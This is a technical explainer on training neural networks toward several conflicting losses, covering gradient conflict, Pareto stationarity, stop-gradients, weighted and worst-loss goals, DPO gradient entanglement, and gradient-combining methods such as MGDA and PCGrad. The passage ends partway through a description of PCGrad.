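# Training a neural network toward conflicting outputs with combined or blocked gradients

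## How one network learns several outputs at once

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make its outputs good. One network often has several outputs. For example, a vision system may label the objects in an image and estimate how far away each one is. Both tasks rely on edges and shapes, so it saves computation to find these once, in a part of the network that all outputs share, called the trunk. Each output is then produced by its own part, called a head. Each output also has its own loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. A change to the trunk that lowers one loss may raise another.

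Much of the work on this problem comes from multi-task learning, which trains one model for several tasks together. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*. One of their examples is a vision system that must segment an image, estimate depth and predict the orientation of surfaces, and they treat training language models to be helpful, harmless and honest as another case of the same problem. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that joint training sometimes gives worse results than training on each task alone. Researchers in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and self-supervised learning (learning from targets built out of the data itself) approached the problem differently. They often train a network on targets that the same network produced, and they block some of the influence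 that the loss would otherwise have on the parameters. Some proposals in AI alignment need ideas from both lines of work, because they train a network to produce an honest output alongside an unwanted one, such as a prediction of what a human would answer.

### One shared parameter and two heads

Write θ for the list of all parameters and L(θ) for a loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast L changes as that parameter increases. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

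θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small positive number, the step size. Gradients here are always gradients of losses, and the step always goes against them.

Backpropagation is the usual way to compute the gradient. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to shrink the difference between actual and desired output. It uses the chain rule of calculus. When one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall derivative is the product of the steps' derivatives.

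The smallest network that shows what happens in a trunk has one shared parameter, w, and two heads with one parameter each, a and b. For an input x, the trunk computes h and the heads compute y₁ and y₂:

h = w·x,  y₁ = a·h,  y₂ = b·h

The outputs have targets t₁ and t₂, and each loss is half the squared error:

L₁ = ½(y₁ − t₁)²,  L₂ = ½(y₂ − t₂)²

The parameter w affects L₁ by changing h, which changes y₁, which changes L₁. It affects L₂ by way of y₂ instead. The chain rule gives one product for each path:

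∂L₁/∂w = (∂L₁/∂y₁)·(∂y₁/∂h)·(∂h/∂w) = (y₁ − t₁)·a·x

∂L₂/∂w = (∂L₂/∂y₂)·(∂y₂/∂h)·(∂h/∂w) = (y₂ − t₂)·b·x

Each head parameter affects only one loss. For L₁, ∂L₁/∂a = (y₁ − t₁)·h and ∂L₁/∂b = 0. For L₂, ∂L₂/∂b = (y₂ − t₂)·h and ∂L₂/∂a = 0, so w is the only parameter that affects both losses.

The same rule applies to real networks, which have many paths. The derivative of an output with respect to any earlier quantity is the sum, over every path between them, of the product of the derivatives along that path. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, credit this form of the rule to Bauer (1974). They also explain that nobody computes it path by path because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the network's size. Backpropagation works backwards from the output and reuses intermediate results, so its running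 time grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, write the same architecture for networks of any size. With g for the trunk and fᵢ for head i, output i is

yᵢ = fᵢ(g(x; θ_shared); θᵢ)

### The joint goal and the weighted sum

Two losses do not yet say what a good network is. If one setting of the parameters has the lower L₁ and another has the lower L₂, then, as Sener and Koltun point out, nobody can rank the two without saying how much each task matters. The joint goal is the designer's answer: a single criterion over all the outputs together, written J(θ) when it is a function to minimise. The commonest choice is a weighted sum, which papers also call scalarization:

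J(θ) = c₁L₁(θ) + c₂L₂(θ), with fixed weights c₁, c₂ ≥ 0

Another option is to minimise the largest of the weighted losses, which suits a designer who cares about the worst-performing output. Some goals are hard to write as any combination of the available losses.

The weighted sum has one property that matters for everything else. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∇J = c₁∇L₁ + c₂∇L₂

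When a programmer adds the two losses and runs backpropagation once, the contributions from the two paths add up at w, each multiplied by its weight. The result is the gradient of one function, J. A small enough step against this gradient lowers J unless the gradient is already zero, even when the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions. In practice each step uses a random sample of the data, so this holds on average and not at every step. Yu and colleagues, whose paper is about repairing such conflicts, agree that averaging the gradients should in principle lower the combined objective. They say conflict does damage only alongside other conditions, such as one gradient being far larger than the other.

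### Conflict and trade-offs

Put numbers into the small network. Let x = 1, let all three parameters equal 1, and let the targets be t₁ = 3 and t₂ = 0. Both outputs equal 1, so L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 0.5. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of the two losses on the shared parameters. Here they are single numbers, g₁ = −2 and g₂ = 1. This is a gradient conflict, which means a negative inner product:

g₁·g₂ < 0

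With the heads held fixed and a step size of η = 0.1, a step against g₁ alone moves w to 1.2, which lowers L₁ from 2 to 1.62 and raises L₂ from 0.5 to 0.72. A step against the equally weighted sum instead moves w to 1.1, giving L₁ = 1.805 and L₂ = 0.605. The total loss falls from 2.5 to 2.41, although the second output gets worse.

If the heads are updated too, the same step takes a to 1.2 and b to 0.9, and both losses fall, L₁ to about 1.41 and L₂ to about 0.49. L₂ falls because the change in b more than offsets the increase caused by the trunk's update. The network can meet both targets exactly, for instance with w = 1, a = 3 and b = 0. A conflict between gradients at one point in parameter space therefore does not show that the two tasks are incompatible.

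*Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* (2021) argues that each loss in multi-task learning belongs to its own output, so a designer could always train a separate model for each output, and sharing parameters is a matter of efficiency. The paper contrasts this with fairness problems, where a single model must be accurate without discriminating by race or gender, so the designer cannot avoid the trade-off by training separate models.

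Fixing both heads at 1 turns the small network into a case of that harder sort. The two outputs are then the same number, w, and it cannot be both 3 and 0. The theory of multi-objective optimisation describes what is left to choose from. A setting θ is Pareto optimal when no loss can go down without another going up. In symbols:

no θ′ has Lᵢ(θ′) ≤ Lᵢ(θ) for every i and Lᵢ(θ′) < Lᵢ(θ) for some i

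With the heads fixed, the Pareto optimal values of w are those from 0 to 3. The choice among them depends on how the joint goal weights the two losses. Equal weights give w = 1.5, and weighting L₂ twice as heavily as L₁ gives w = 1.

Training cannot test for Pareto optimality directly, because that would mean comparing a setting with every other one. It can test a local condition. A point is Pareto stationary when some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

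λ₁∇L₁(θ) + λ₂∇L₂(θ) = 0, with λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

At a stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, no direction lowers every loss to first order. At w = 1 with the heads fixed, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make this average zero, since ⅓·(−2) + ⅔·1 = 0. In a trunk with many parameters, stationarity is a much stronger condition than conflict, because two gradients at an obtuse angle still leave directions that lower both losses. There is no such direction only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

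Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary. The converse requires the losses to be convex, that is, bowl-shaped with no separate dips. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states that with convex losses a stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal (no other point lowers all the losses at once), and with strictly convex losses it is Pareto optimal. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, and even in the small network, once its heads are free again, a stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. When w, a and b are all zero, every derivative vanishes, so the point is Pareto stationary and gradient descent never leaves it. But the point is not Pareto optimal, because L₁ is 4.5 there and moving to w = 1, a = 3, b = 0 lowers it to zero without raising L₂.

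### Stop-gradients and semi-gradients

Everything so far used the full gradient, with every path open. Software for training networks also lets a programmer close a path. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged and treats it as a constant when backpropagation computes derivatives:

sg(z) = z in the forward pass, ∂sg(z)/∂z = 0 in the backward pass

The documentation of the machine-learning library JAX illustrates the stop-gradient with the square of x at x = 3, where the value is 9 and the derivative is 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the derivative is 0. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* does the same thing, which is why people also call this detaching a value.

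A programmer can also stop only some occurrences of a quantity. The product x·sg(x) again has the value 9 at x = 3, and its derivative comes out as 3, half of the true one. An update direction of this kind, computed with one or more paths blocked, is a semi-gradient. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define it by giving the loss two copies of the parameters, one for the open occurrences and one for the stopped ones. Writing the loss as O(θ, sg(θ)), the semi-gradient is

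∇₁O(θ, θ)

the derivative with respect to the first copy only, taken where both copies have the same value.

The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the standard case is temporal-difference learning. A network v estimates how much reward will follow from a state s. After the system receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, r + v(s′) is a better-informed estimate for s, and training moves v(s) towards it. A stop-gradient on r + v(s′) keeps this target fixed, so that training doesn't also move it towards v(s). MindSpore's *per sample gradients*, a tutorial for another such library, uses a linear v with three parameters and states that the resulting update is not the gradient of any loss function. In the tutorial's example, the update is (3.6, 1.8, −3.6). A step against the full gradient of half the squared error would be (1.8, −1.8, −3.6), which moves the second parameter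 in the opposite direction.

### Altering gradients and blocking paths

Whatever the method, training amounts to a rule that assigns a step to each setting of the parameters. That rule is the update field, U:

θ ← θ + ηU(θ)

For ordinary training on a weighted sum, U = −∇J. Designers depart from it in two ways.

One way to train the trunk on conflicting losses is to alter their gradients before adding them. Backpropagation runs through every path and computes g₁ and g₂ in full. A rule A, other than a fixed weighted sum, then combines them, so the trunk's step is −A(g₁, g₂). Yu and colleagues, for example, remove from each of two conflicting gradients the component that opposes the other. The other way is to block a path so that part of a gradient never reaches the trunk. In the small network, a stop-gradient between the trunk and the second head changes y₂ = b·h into y₂ = b·sg(h). This leaves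 the value of y₂ unchanged, and L₂ still trains b, but L₂ no longer contributes to the gradient for w.

From the starting point above, with equal weights and η = 0.1, the plain sum moves w from 1 to 1.1. Yu and colleagues' rule leaves w at 1, because two conflicting gradients on a single parameter point in exactly opposite directions and the rule removes both. Blocking the second path moves w to 1.2. When the heads also move, the blocked step leaves L₂ at about 0.58, while the plain sum lowers it to 0.49. But the total loss falls further under the blocked step, to 1.80 rather than 1.90, because the trunk moves twice as far. A falling total over a few steps is therefore poor evidence that a blocked update follows the joint goal.

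An altering rule uses the gradients computed at each training step, whereas the designer sets a block before training starts. Yu and colleagues' altering rule changes the gradients only when they conflict. Such rules generally need a separate backward pass through the trunk for each loss, and Sener and Koltun warn that training time then grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A block adds no computation, but it removes a loss's influence on the trunk whether that influence would have hurt or helped the other output. A block can also be more selective. When a loss reaches the trunk by several paths, as a penalty on disagreement between two heads does, a stop-gradient can close one path and leave the others open, while an altering rule works only with the sum of that loss's gradients over all the paths.

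Neither departure guarantees that U is still the gradient of an objective. Shen and colleagues describe the worst case for blocked paths, in which the update field may not be the gradient of any objective, and training can loop indefinitely without making progress even though each step follows the rule.

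## Stating the joint goal and measuring the conflict

The joint goal has to be stated first, because nobody can judge an update without knowing what the trained network should satisfy. A weighted sum of the losses is the easiest goal to train, and when every weight is positive, any network parameters that minimise it are Pareto optimal. However, someone has to pick the weights. Equal weights rarely mean equal importance, because a loss in the hundreds swamps one that stays below 1. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, warn that suitable weights differ from problem to problem and that training tends to favour whichever loss dominates the sum.

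### Alternatives to the weighted sum

The worst-loss goal, which minimises the largest weighted loss, needs a correction for how hard each task is:

J(θ) = maxᵢ cᵢ(Lᵢ(θ) − uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the lowest value that loss i reaches when the network trains on it alone. Without this correction, a task that is hard for any network would always count as the worst. Papers call the criterion Chebyshev or Tchebycheff scalarization. Only the worst loss contributes to its gradient, and the gradient jumps when a different loss becomes the worst. Celik and colleagues therefore use a smooth version,

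J(θ) = (1/τ) log Σᵢ exp(τcᵢ(Lᵢ(θ) − uᵢ))

whose gradient mixes the gradients of all the losses and leans towards the worst ones, more strongly as τ grows. The weights cᵢ are still there, so the designer still has to put the losses on a common scale.

When the second output only has to be good enough, the goal can be to minimise L₁ subject to L₂ ≤ ε. The limit ε is in the units of L₂ and is often easier to choose than relative weights for the two losses. The usual training method minimises L₁ + μ(L₂ − ε), raising the multiplier μ while L₂ is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) notes that these updates can become unstable when the losses are not convex.

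A fourth kind of goal is asymmetric: output B should follow output A, but A must not bend toward B. Adding a consistency term, a loss that penalises disagreement between two outputs, to a weighted sum does not express this. Suppose A's target is 3, B's target is 0, and the designer minimises

J = ½(y_A − 3)² + ½y_B² + ½(y_A − y_B)²

The minimum is at y_A = 2 and y_B = 1, so the pull toward B lowers A's output by a third, from 3 to 2. Under the asymmetric goal, A stays at 3 and B settles at 1.5, halfway between its own target and A's output. Multiplying A's loss by 10 in the joint goal raises y_A to about 2.86. The weighted sum approaches the asymmetric goal only as A's weight grows without limit.

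Two outputs with a common trunk make this goal harder to write down, because the trunk's parameters belong to both. One option is a problem with two levels, which mathematicians call bilevel optimisation:

minimise L_B(θ) among the settings θ that minimise L_A(θ)

where L_B includes the consistency term. Even this leaves a gap. If many settings tie for the lowest L_A, then L_B chooses among them, and the choice can change A's answers on inputs for which the training data has no target. The designer has to decide whether that counts as bending.

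### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose training could end at any of three solutions, P, Q and R, and the designer weights L₁ by c and L₂ by 1 − c:

| Solution | L₁ | L₂ | Weighted sum | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 − c | 1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 1 | 0 | c | 1 |

All three are Pareto optimal, since moving from any one of them to another lowers one loss and raises the other. For Q to have the lowest weighted sum, both c and 1 − c would have to be at least 0.6, which is impossible because they add up to 1. So no choice of weights in the weighted sum selects Q, but the worst-loss criterion with equal weights does.

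Q also minimises L₁ subject to L₂ ≤ 0.7, but training with a multiplier μ doesn't find it. At any moment, this method minimises the weighted sum L₁ + μL₂. While μ is below 1, P has the lowest sum but exceeds the limit on L₂, so μ rises. Once μ passes 1, R has the lowest sum and is well within the limit, so μ falls again.

In a real network, the solutions form a continuous range, and the losses of the Pareto optimal ones make up the Pareto front. The same problem appears wherever the front bulges towards higher losses. A point on the bulge can have zero gradient for some choice of loss weights, but it maximizes the weighted sum along the front, so even a tiny disturbance sends gradient descent towards one end.

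Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when this happens in linear networks with a shared layer, one linear head per task and squared-error losses. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own best loss at once. The front is then a single point, and minimizing the weighted sum of the losses reaches it for any positive weights. They add that the same holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. The difficulty begins when the shared layer is too narrow for all the tasks.

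Let ŷᵢ be the list of the best linear predictions for task i on the training examples. When the shared layer has one unit, the weighted sum can reach every Pareto optimal solution if it is possible to flip the signs of some of the ŷᵢ so that no two of them have a negative inner product. Flipping a sign doesn't change what the network can fit, because a head can multiply by −1. Under mild technical assumptions, the condition is also necessary. With two tasks, a single flip is always enough to satisfy it, so the weighted sum can reach every Pareto optimal solution in these networks. With three tasks, the condition fails if all three inner products are negative, because each flip changes the sign of two of them and at least one always stays negative. The probability that random predictions satisfy the condition shrinks exponentially in the square of the number of tasks. A similar condition covers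 a shared layer with one unit fewer than there are tasks.

Hu and colleagues then tested three tasks that fail the condition, using a dataset of robot-arm movements in which the network predicts torques from position, velocity and acceleration. They fitted 100,000 models, each with random weights on the task losses. The solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well and the others did badly, leaving much of the middle of the front empty. Two methods that combine the gradients differently at each step found solutions in the middle.

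As a repair, they also propose tossing a coin to choose between two trained models for each answer, which gives an expected loss halfway between theirs. Choosing between P and R this way gives an average loss of 0.5 on each task, lower than Q's on both tasks. But every answer still comes from one of the extremes, so the repair does not help a designer who needs each answer to be balanced. The theory covers only linear networks in which all tasks share the same inputs and, among shared layers that are too small, only the narrowest and widest. It shows that a gap can exist, but not how often large non-linear networks have one.

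### Learning a range of trade-offs in one run

A designer who can't fix the weights in advance could train one network per weighting, at great cost. Celik and colleagues train a single network that covers the whole range. Their method, MOSEL, splits the network into an early part that builds features and a late part that also receives a list of preference weights. For each batch of data, the procedure has three steps:

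1. It draws a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. It feeds these weights into the late part, where a small added layer rescales and shifts the features accordingly.
3. It combines the losses using the same weights, either as a weighted sum or with the smooth worst-loss formula, and updates both parts after one backward pass. The late part uses a smaller step size.

After training, the user sets the preference weights as an input and gets the matching trade-off without retraining. On a face-attribute dataset, the method added 672 parameters to a network of about 17.5 million and took as long as ordinary training with equal weights.

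The harder test was accuracy against fairness, where the two losses compete. The score was the relative hypervolume, roughly the share of the space between the best and worst corners that a method's solutions cover. On a dataset of face images, MOSEL scored 0.70 with the weighted sum and 0.73 with the smooth worst-loss formula, while COSMOS, an earlier single-run method, scored 0.18. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, however, adjusting the decision thresholds of an ordinary classifier after training scored 0.65, compared with MOSEL's 0.57. The worst-loss formula can in theory reach more of the front than the weighted sum, but on census data it scored 0.78 and the weighted sum scored 0.85.

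Celik and colleagues prove that solutions of their training problem are Pareto stationary, which is weaker than Pareto optimal. Their proof assumes that the early part of the network is optimal for every preference. But training on one random preference per batch pushes only the average gradient over preferences to zero, which is an easier condition to meet. Someone also still has to choose the preference weights when the network is used, which they say gets harder as the number of objectives grows.

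### Measuring a conflict

With the goal settled, the designer can measure how far the losses pull the trunk apart. The basic measure is the cosine of the angle φ between the two gradients:

cos φ = g₁·g₂ / (|g₁||g₂|)

where |g| is the length of g. The cosine is negative exactly when the gradients conflict. It ignores their sizes, so Yu and colleagues add a measure of how similar those are:

Φ = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

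This equals 1 for gradients of equal length and falls towards 0 as one outgrows the other. A ratio of ten to one gives about 0.2. Large ratios are common. Yoon, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Chebyshev Center-Based Direction Selection for Multi-Objective Optimization and Training PINNs*, describe unequal gradients as a standard difficulty in networks that solve physics equations, where separate losses cover the equation, the boundary and the starting conditions. (Their Chebyshev centre is a way to pick an update direction, not the worst-loss goal.)

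Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes along a step. Yu and colleagues estimate it by taking a step from θ to θ′ and comparing the new total loss L with the value that the gradient predicted:

H = 2[L(θ′) − L(θ) − ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ)]

A large positive H means that the loss ended up well above the prediction.

These numbers all come from random batches of data, so they are noisy. If the two gradients come from separate batches, the noise averages out of their inner product but still adds to both lengths, so the cosine shrinks towards zero. For example, if two true gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, adding independent noise with a squared length of 9 to each gives a measured cosine of around −0.05. The true gradients can therefore conflict strongly even when the measured cosine is near zero. If both losses use the same batch, the noise in the two gradients is correlated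 and can push the cosine either way. The noise can be checked by computing the gradient of one loss on two separate batches and taking the cosine between them. If that cosine is close to zero, a slightly negative cosine between the gradients of the two losses means little.

### When conflict does harm

For conflict to do damage, Yu and colleagues argue, unequal gradient sizes must come together with high curvature.

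An example with one shared parameter u shows how. Let L₁ = 50u² and L₂ = ½(u − 1.1)², and start at u = 0.1, where both losses are 0.5. The gradients are 10 and −1, so they conflict and the first dominates. A gradient step on the total loss with step size 0.01 lowers L₁ to 0.005 and raises L₂ to 0.59, so the total falls from 1 to 0.6. With step size 0.03, the linear estimate from the gradient is that L₁ will fall by 2.7, more than its starting value. Instead, u overshoots to −0.17, which raises L₁ to 1.45 and L₂ to 0.81. The linear estimate overstates the gain on the dominant loss and slightly understates the damage to the other, and the total more than doubles.

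L₁ would have overshot even without a second loss, so much of the effect here comes from curvature. The second output also gets worse because the step almost entirely follows the first loss's gradient, which is larger than the second's and conflicts with it.

Yu and colleagues also prove a version of the claim. They compare a plain step with one that first removes the conflicting parts of the gradients, and they give conditions under which the altered step leaves the total loss no higher. The curvature must be high enough, the step must be large enough, and the gradients must satisfy

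cos φ ≤ −Φ

Two gradients of equal length meet the last condition only if they point in exactly opposite directions. If one is ten times as long as the other, any angle above about 101° is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they apply to a single step.

The experimental support is narrower. It comes from a simulated robot trained on two tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, with the measures tracked for the first 100 iterations. The curvature stayed positive and rose. Among the steps with conflicting gradients, the condition on angle and size held most of the time until the robot began to solve the second task, then less often. That fits the hypothesis, but one pair of tasks can't separate the effects of the three causes, and the curvature rose in much the same way for the altered method, which learned the tasks better.

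### One layer or the whole network

The inner product of two losses' gradients over the whole trunk is the sum of their inner products in each layer. If the gradients agree strongly in one layer (+5) and conflict in another (−2), the total is +3, which hides the conflict. Layers with large gradients also dominate the whole-network cosine.

In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in language models. They trained models on the same conversations and reasoning problems in eight languages, with one loss per language. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the cosines between the languages' gradients varied widely and were often negative. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, which started out stronger in many languages, the cosines stayed positive on average, with occasional sharp drops. Conflicts tended to be concentrated in particular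 layers, often the early or late ones.

Their layer-by-layer figure counts a step as a conflict if the gradients of at least one pair of languages have a negative cosine. Eight languages make 28 pairs. If each pair went negative independently on a tenth of the steps, about 95% of steps would count as conflicts, so the figure is better for comparing layers than for judging how serious the conflict is.

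Stationarity can also be defined layer by layer, or for other blocks of parameters. Hoang and colleagues divide the parameters into blocks and call a point bucketwise Pareto stationary if, within each block, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. The weights may differ from block to block. Ordinary Pareto stationarity is stricter because it requires the same weights in every block. Consider two blocks of one parameter each, with g₁ = (1, 1) and g₂ = (−1, −2). Within each block the two gradients have opposite signs, so no change to that block alone can lower both losses to first order. But a small step in the direction (−1.5, 1) does lower both, because for each loss the decrease from changing one parameter is larger than the increase from changing the other. A method that resolves conflicts block by block can therefore stop at a point like this, even though changing the blocks together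 would still lower both losses.

In their experiments, the distinction made little practical difference. Average scores varied by at most 1.3 points whether they resolved conflicts within single layers, within blocks of various sizes or over the whole model. The main benefit of working in blocks was that it reduced peak memory by about 29%. Measuring by layer helps to locate a conflict, but these results do not show that the conflict has to be resolved within that layer.

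### Preference losses that tie two probabilities together

Language models often learn from pairs of answers, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

−log σ(β[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

where π(y_w) and π(y_l) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the preferred and the rejected answer, π_ref is the model before this training, σ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the margin between the two log-probabilities. It falls whenever the margin grows, even if the good answer becomes less likely.

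Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed how this happens and named it gradient entanglement. Let a be the gradient of log π(y_w) and b the gradient of log π(y_l). These are gradients of log-probabilities, not losses. One small training step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

Δlog π(y_w) ≈ C(|a|² − a·b)

Δlog π(y_l) ≈ C(a·b − |b|²)

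where C is positive. Raising the good answer and lowering the bad one are two aims with conflicting gradients whenever a·b is positive. Conflict alone does not send either probability the wrong way. That takes an inner product larger than one of the squared lengths. With |a| = 1, |b| = 2 and a cosine of 0.8, a·b is 1.6. The good answer's log-probability then falls by 0.6C and the bad one's by 2.4C, so the margin grows as intended while the good answer becomes less likely.

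In tests on a dataset of summaries with human preferences, the log-probabilities of the good and bad answers tended to rise together in Mistral 7B and fall together in Llama-3 8B. The researchers traced the large inner products between the two answers' gradients to wording that the answers share. To test this, they trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages, using pairs of answers that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". When the answer was that single word, training made the good answer more likely. When the same words followed it in both answers, training made the good answer less likely, and longer endings increased the drop. Compared word by word, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

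The formula did not fully predict the result of this experiment. Under its conditions, the good answer should have become more likely even with the shared endings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for a single small step was too loose.

A better optimiser would not solve this problem on its own, because the joint goal leaves out something the designer wanted. In their tests, adding a loss term that rewards the good answer's own probability did raise that probability. They also suggested dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting, which to first order prevents the good answer from becoming less likely and the bad one from becoming more likely. Another suggestion was to contrast only the words that matter. By 2026 similar ideas had spread to training on several rewards at once. Lu and Jiang list one method that normalises each reward's contribution before summing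 the contributions, and another that builds its step from a separate gradient for each objective.

### Interference between alignment objectives

Lu and Jiang studied reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model samples answers, reward functions score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. They rewarded accuracy, clarity and brevity together on a set of mathematics problems. They compared their own method of combining the objectives with nine existing ones, including a weighted sum, a smooth worst-loss criterion and a multiplier method. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved.

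Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the other was on Qwen3-1.7B with the plain weighted sum. The choice of goal made less difference than the choice of model. On the Qwen2.5 models, the worst-loss and multiplier methods also lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from their peaks.

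Qwen2.5-1.5B was also trained on accuracy alone, to test whether accuracy had fallen simply because this kind of training is unstable. Accuracy finished at 0.535, against 0.359 when the model trained on all three objectives with equal weights, and its drop from the peak was 0.059 instead of 0.141. Most of the decline therefore came from the other objectives. The pattern was similar in a programming test, where solutions shrank from 73 to 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and they scored higher on faithfulness to the article but covered almost none of it.

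Lu and Jiang report that interference also occurs when the objectives' gradients do not strongly conflict, so a designer who watches only the cosine can miss it. Their own explanation uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Let s be the combined score of an answer and r its reward on one objective. An idealised training step multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηs) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average reward then changes by

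Δr ≈ η·Cov(r, s)

where the covariance is over the answers that the model currently gives to the same prompt. Suppose the model gives two answers equally often, a correct one that is long and a wrong one that is short. If brevity has a weight of 0.6 and accuracy 0.4, the wrong answer has the higher combined score. The covariance between accuracy and the score is −0.05, and training makes the model less accurate. The sign can also change during training, because the model's answers change.

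The evidence for this account is mixed. In a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the score on 42% of prompts, far more than any other objective, but it fell by only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. In the mathematics runs, the covariance between accuracy and the score was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The formula describes only one small step, and it did not predict this fall, which is the study's main example.

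They nevertheless built a controller on it, COVER, which raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. In its best setting on the mathematics problems, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached the target in that setting, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the joint goal rather than from pursuing the original one better.

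## Combining the gradients into one step

Lu and Jiang's controller reweights the objectives by tracking how their rewards vary together. Five better-known methods compute new weights at every training step from the gradients themselves. With two losses, each of them updates the trunk by

θ ← θ − ηd,  d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂

and they differ only in how they choose the weights α₁ and α₂. (The heads keep their ordinary gradient steps.) A small step lowers loss i by about η(gᵢ·d). A direction d is conflict-free when it has no negative inner product with any of the gradients, so that no loss rises to first order.

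One pair of gradients is enough to separate the methods:

g₁ = (1, 0),  g₂ = (−3, 1)

Their inner product is −3, and g₂ is about 3.16 times as long as g₁. The plain average is (−1, 0.5). Its inner products with the two gradients are −1 and 3.5, so it lowers loss 2 quickly and raises loss 1. A step that lowers both losses needs

g₁·d = α₁ − 3α₂ > 0 and g₂·d = −3α₁ + 10α₂ > 0

so the ratio α₁/α₂ has to lie between 3 and 3⅓. Equal weights are far outside that range.

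### MGDA: the shortest weighted average

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, comes from Désidéri (2012), and Sener and Koltun adapted it to neural networks. It takes the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients:

minimise |α₁g₁ + α₂g₂| with α₁, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ = 1

For two losses the answer is

α₁ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|²

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Here α₁ = 13/17 and α₂ = 4/17, which gives d = (1/17, 4/17). Both inner products equal 1/17, so both losses fall at the same rate. The geometry explains why. The weighted averages of two gradients form a line segment, and the shortest vector from the origin to the segment meets it at a right angle, so d·(g₁ − g₂) = 0. The exception is when the nearest point is an end of the segment. Then d is the shorter gradient alone, and the other loss falls at least as fast.

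With more losses, Sener and Koltun find the weights with a procedure called Frank–Wolfe:

1. Compute the inner products of all pairs of gradients, and start from equal weights.
2. Find the gradient that has the smallest inner product with the current average.
3. Shift weight towards that gradient, using the two-gradient formula to decide how much.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

This takes little compute because it works with one number per pair of losses rather than millions of parameters. Sener and Koltun also avoid a separate backward pass for each loss by using the gradients with respect to the trunk's output, which a single pass computes for all the losses. Their method then minimises an upper bound on the original length. They prove that it still reaches a Pareto optimal solution under assumptions they call realistic, although for non-convex losses MGDA itself guarantees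 only stationarity.

MGDA's step is zero exactly when the point is Pareto stationary, so it stops at the first such point it reaches, whatever the trade-off between the losses there. It can also stall early. Suppose loss 1 has almost converged and g₁ has shrunk to (0.01, 0). The shortest average is then at most 0.01 long, however large g₂ is, so loss 2 almost stops improving as well. If g₁ reaches zero, MGDA stops, even where loss 2 could fall further without raising loss 1.

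Two opposed gradients cause a similar stall. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* tests this with ten clients that train an image classifier together while an attacker submits a reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA gives the opposed pair weights near ½ each, so the step almost vanishes. A variant that caps every weight keeps the step long enough for the classifier to learn but no longer guarantees a conflict-free direction.

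### PCGrad and UPGrad: projecting each gradient

PCGrad is the altering rule from Yu and colleagues that removes opposing components. For each loss i, it does the following:

1. It makes a copy g of the gradient gᵢ.
2. It goes through the other gradients in random order. Whenever g·gⱼ is negative, it replaces g by g − (g·gⱼ/|gⱼ|²)gⱼ, which has no component along gⱼ.
3. It adds the finished copy to the step.

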